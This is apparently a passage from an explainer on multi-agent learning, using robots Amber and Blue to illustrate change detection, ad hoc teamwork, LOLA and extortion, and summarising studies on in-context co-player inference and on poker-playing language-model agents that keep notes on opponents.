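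The agent can use the same kind of check to detect a change and start afresh. In the lift-log example, Amber could stop using its old record whenever Blue goes up on at least eight of the last ten days. If Blue were still going up on 40% of days, this would happen by chance in about 1% of ten-day periods. If Blue had changed to 80%, it would happen in 68% of them. Amber would therefore usually notice the change within about two weeks, instead of needing 34 days. A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change. Amber should keep the old record, since Blue may go back to its old routine when the contract ends.

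### Working with unfamiliar partners

A newly arrived agent has no past record for others to use. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of working with new partners without an agreed way of coordinating. Types help because an agent can prepare them in advance from the behaviour of other partners. If most delivery robots either wait for others at the lift or push in first, Amber can watch a newcomer at the door once or twice and have a fair idea of what it will do next.

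The newcomer may be adapting to Amber at the same time. Vidal and Durfee analyse a game in which two agents each want to match the other's action. As in Mu and colleagues' choosing game, they fail if both keep reacting to each other's last move. If the newcomer always copies Amber, Amber does best to keep its current action, but if the newcomer never changes its action, Amber has to switch to match it.

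Amber can handle both kinds of partner without knowing which it has met. Suppose whenever the two are in different queues, Amber tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or to move to the queue the newcomer was in. They match when Amber stays if the newcomer always copies Amber, and when Amber moves if the newcomer never does. Either way, they match after two tries on average.

Ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that the partners share a goal, but Amber can't assume this of a robot from another firm. Amber can learn about the newcomer's goal from what it does after they end up in the same queue. If it stays, it may want company, and there may be a synergy. If it leaves whenever Amber arrives, it probably wants the queue to itself, and Amber's attempts to join the newcomer are causing a conflict.

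### Allowing for one's effect on the other's learning

So far, Amber has adjusted to Blue's learning without trying to influence it. In the daily door-holding game, suppose Blue holds the door with probability q. Amber returns the favour the next day with probability r if Blue held, and otherwise doesn't hold. Their average daily payoffs are:

- Amber: q(3 − r)
- Blue: q(3r − 1)

An ordinary learner treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed. For any fixed q, Amber's payoff rises as r falls, so Amber learns to return fewer favours. Once r is below one third, Blue's payoff rises as q falls, so Blue learns not to hold. Each ends up with a payoff of 0 when it could have had 2.

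LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, was an early way to avoid this. A LOLA agent calculates how the other agent's behaviour will change after its next learning step, and chooses its own step to do well after that change. For example, say r and q are both 0.5 and Blue raises q by 0.1 × (3r − 1) in each step. If Amber ignores Blue's learning, it calculates that raising r slightly would lower its payoff at a rate of 0.5. If Amber allows for Blue's learning, it calculates that its payoff would rise at a rate of 0.2, because Blue would become more willing to hold the door. Amber therefore becomes more generous purely out of self-interest.

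An agent that can influence another's learning can also exploit it. If Amber fixes r at 0.4, Blue still gains a little by holding and learns to do so every day. The robots have then found the synergy, but Amber takes nearly all of the gain, averaging 2.6 while Blue averages only 0.2. Game theorists call this *extortion*.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods like LOLA need rigid assumptions about how the other agent learns. These assumptions become inconsistent if the other agent is also trying to influence the first agent's learning. A second group of methods avoids calculating the other agent's learning step. The agent treats many of the other's updates as one long game and learns by experience which behaviour leads to good results over the whole game. But these methods require some agents to learn quickly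 and others slowly, and separate firms would have no reason to divide the roles that way.

### Inferring a partner within one encounter

Weis and colleagues tried to avoid both the assumptions and the separate roles. They trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network received the whole history of the current encounter, so it could adapt to its partner during the encounter without changing its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed the weights between encounters.

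Each network played half its encounters against another learning network. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed, randomly chosen rule that set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The networks had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves. With two different learning algorithms, the networks learned to cooperate with each other.

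In two comparison experiments, the networks ended up refusing to cooperate. In the first, they trained only against other learning networks. In the second, they were told at the start which fixed rule they faced, or that they faced another learner. The second result is surprising because these networks had more information and did worse. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on the networks having to identify their partners as they played.

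They tested their explanation in stages. A network trained only against fixed rules learned to recognise its opponent and find the best response within an encounter. They then froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned extortion because the frozen one would reliably adapt to it. When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both came to cooperate.

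Being able to adapt is therefore not enough for a self-interested agent to get a fair share of a synergy. The frozen network adapted well to its opponent, which exploited this, whereas the networks that could also apply pressure reached a more equal result. The experiment is less informative about how agents discover synergies, because the game had only two actions and the same payoffs in every encounter. The joint gain was always there, and the networks had to learn how to obtain it. In a building, Amber would first have to find out that holding the door helps Blue.

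### Poker players with and without memory

Agents that adapt during an encounter lose what they have learned when it ends, unless they can store it. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) tested the effect of storage on agents run by Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025. Three agents played up to 100 hands of poker in each session. The study ran five sessions under each of four conditions, with or without a file of notes that each agent could keep between hands, and with or without advice on poker strategy.

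Lin and Hou had the same language model grade the agents' notes from 0 (nothing about a particular opponent) to 5 (what an opponent thinks of the agent). A different model, GPT-4o, regraded a sample and gave the same grade in about 80% of cases. The table shows the highest grade, averaged over sessions, and how often an agent bluffed because it had predicted that an opponent would fold.

| | Highest grade | Hands with such a bluff |
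|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | 3.0 | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 2.8 | 11.6% |
| Advice only | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% |

Agents with notes also followed a standard cautious strategy less often. When given advice, they followed the strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents without notes. One agent wrote that an opponent folded under pressure late in a hand, then raised three times with weak cards until that opponent folded.

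The complete separation between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lin and Hou graded what the agents had written in their notes and had forbidden the other agents to create any files. An agent without notes might have formed a model of an opponent during a hand and left nothing to grade. Lin and Hou acknowledge that the two groups' instructions differed, and suggest a test in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't save the result.

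The notes weren't especially accurate either. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than guessing. But stronger descriptions tended to be about opponents who differed more. All three players in each session were copies of the same model, so they may not have differed much.

Poker also leaves no room for synergy, because every chip one player wins comes from another. The study therefore shows agents using memory to exploit conflicts, but doesn't test whether memory helps them find joint gains. The most useful notes for finding joint gains would probably be different. "Folds under pressure" helps an agent take chips from an opponent, but to find a shared ride or a parcel it could carry, Amber would need to write down what Blue was trying to do.
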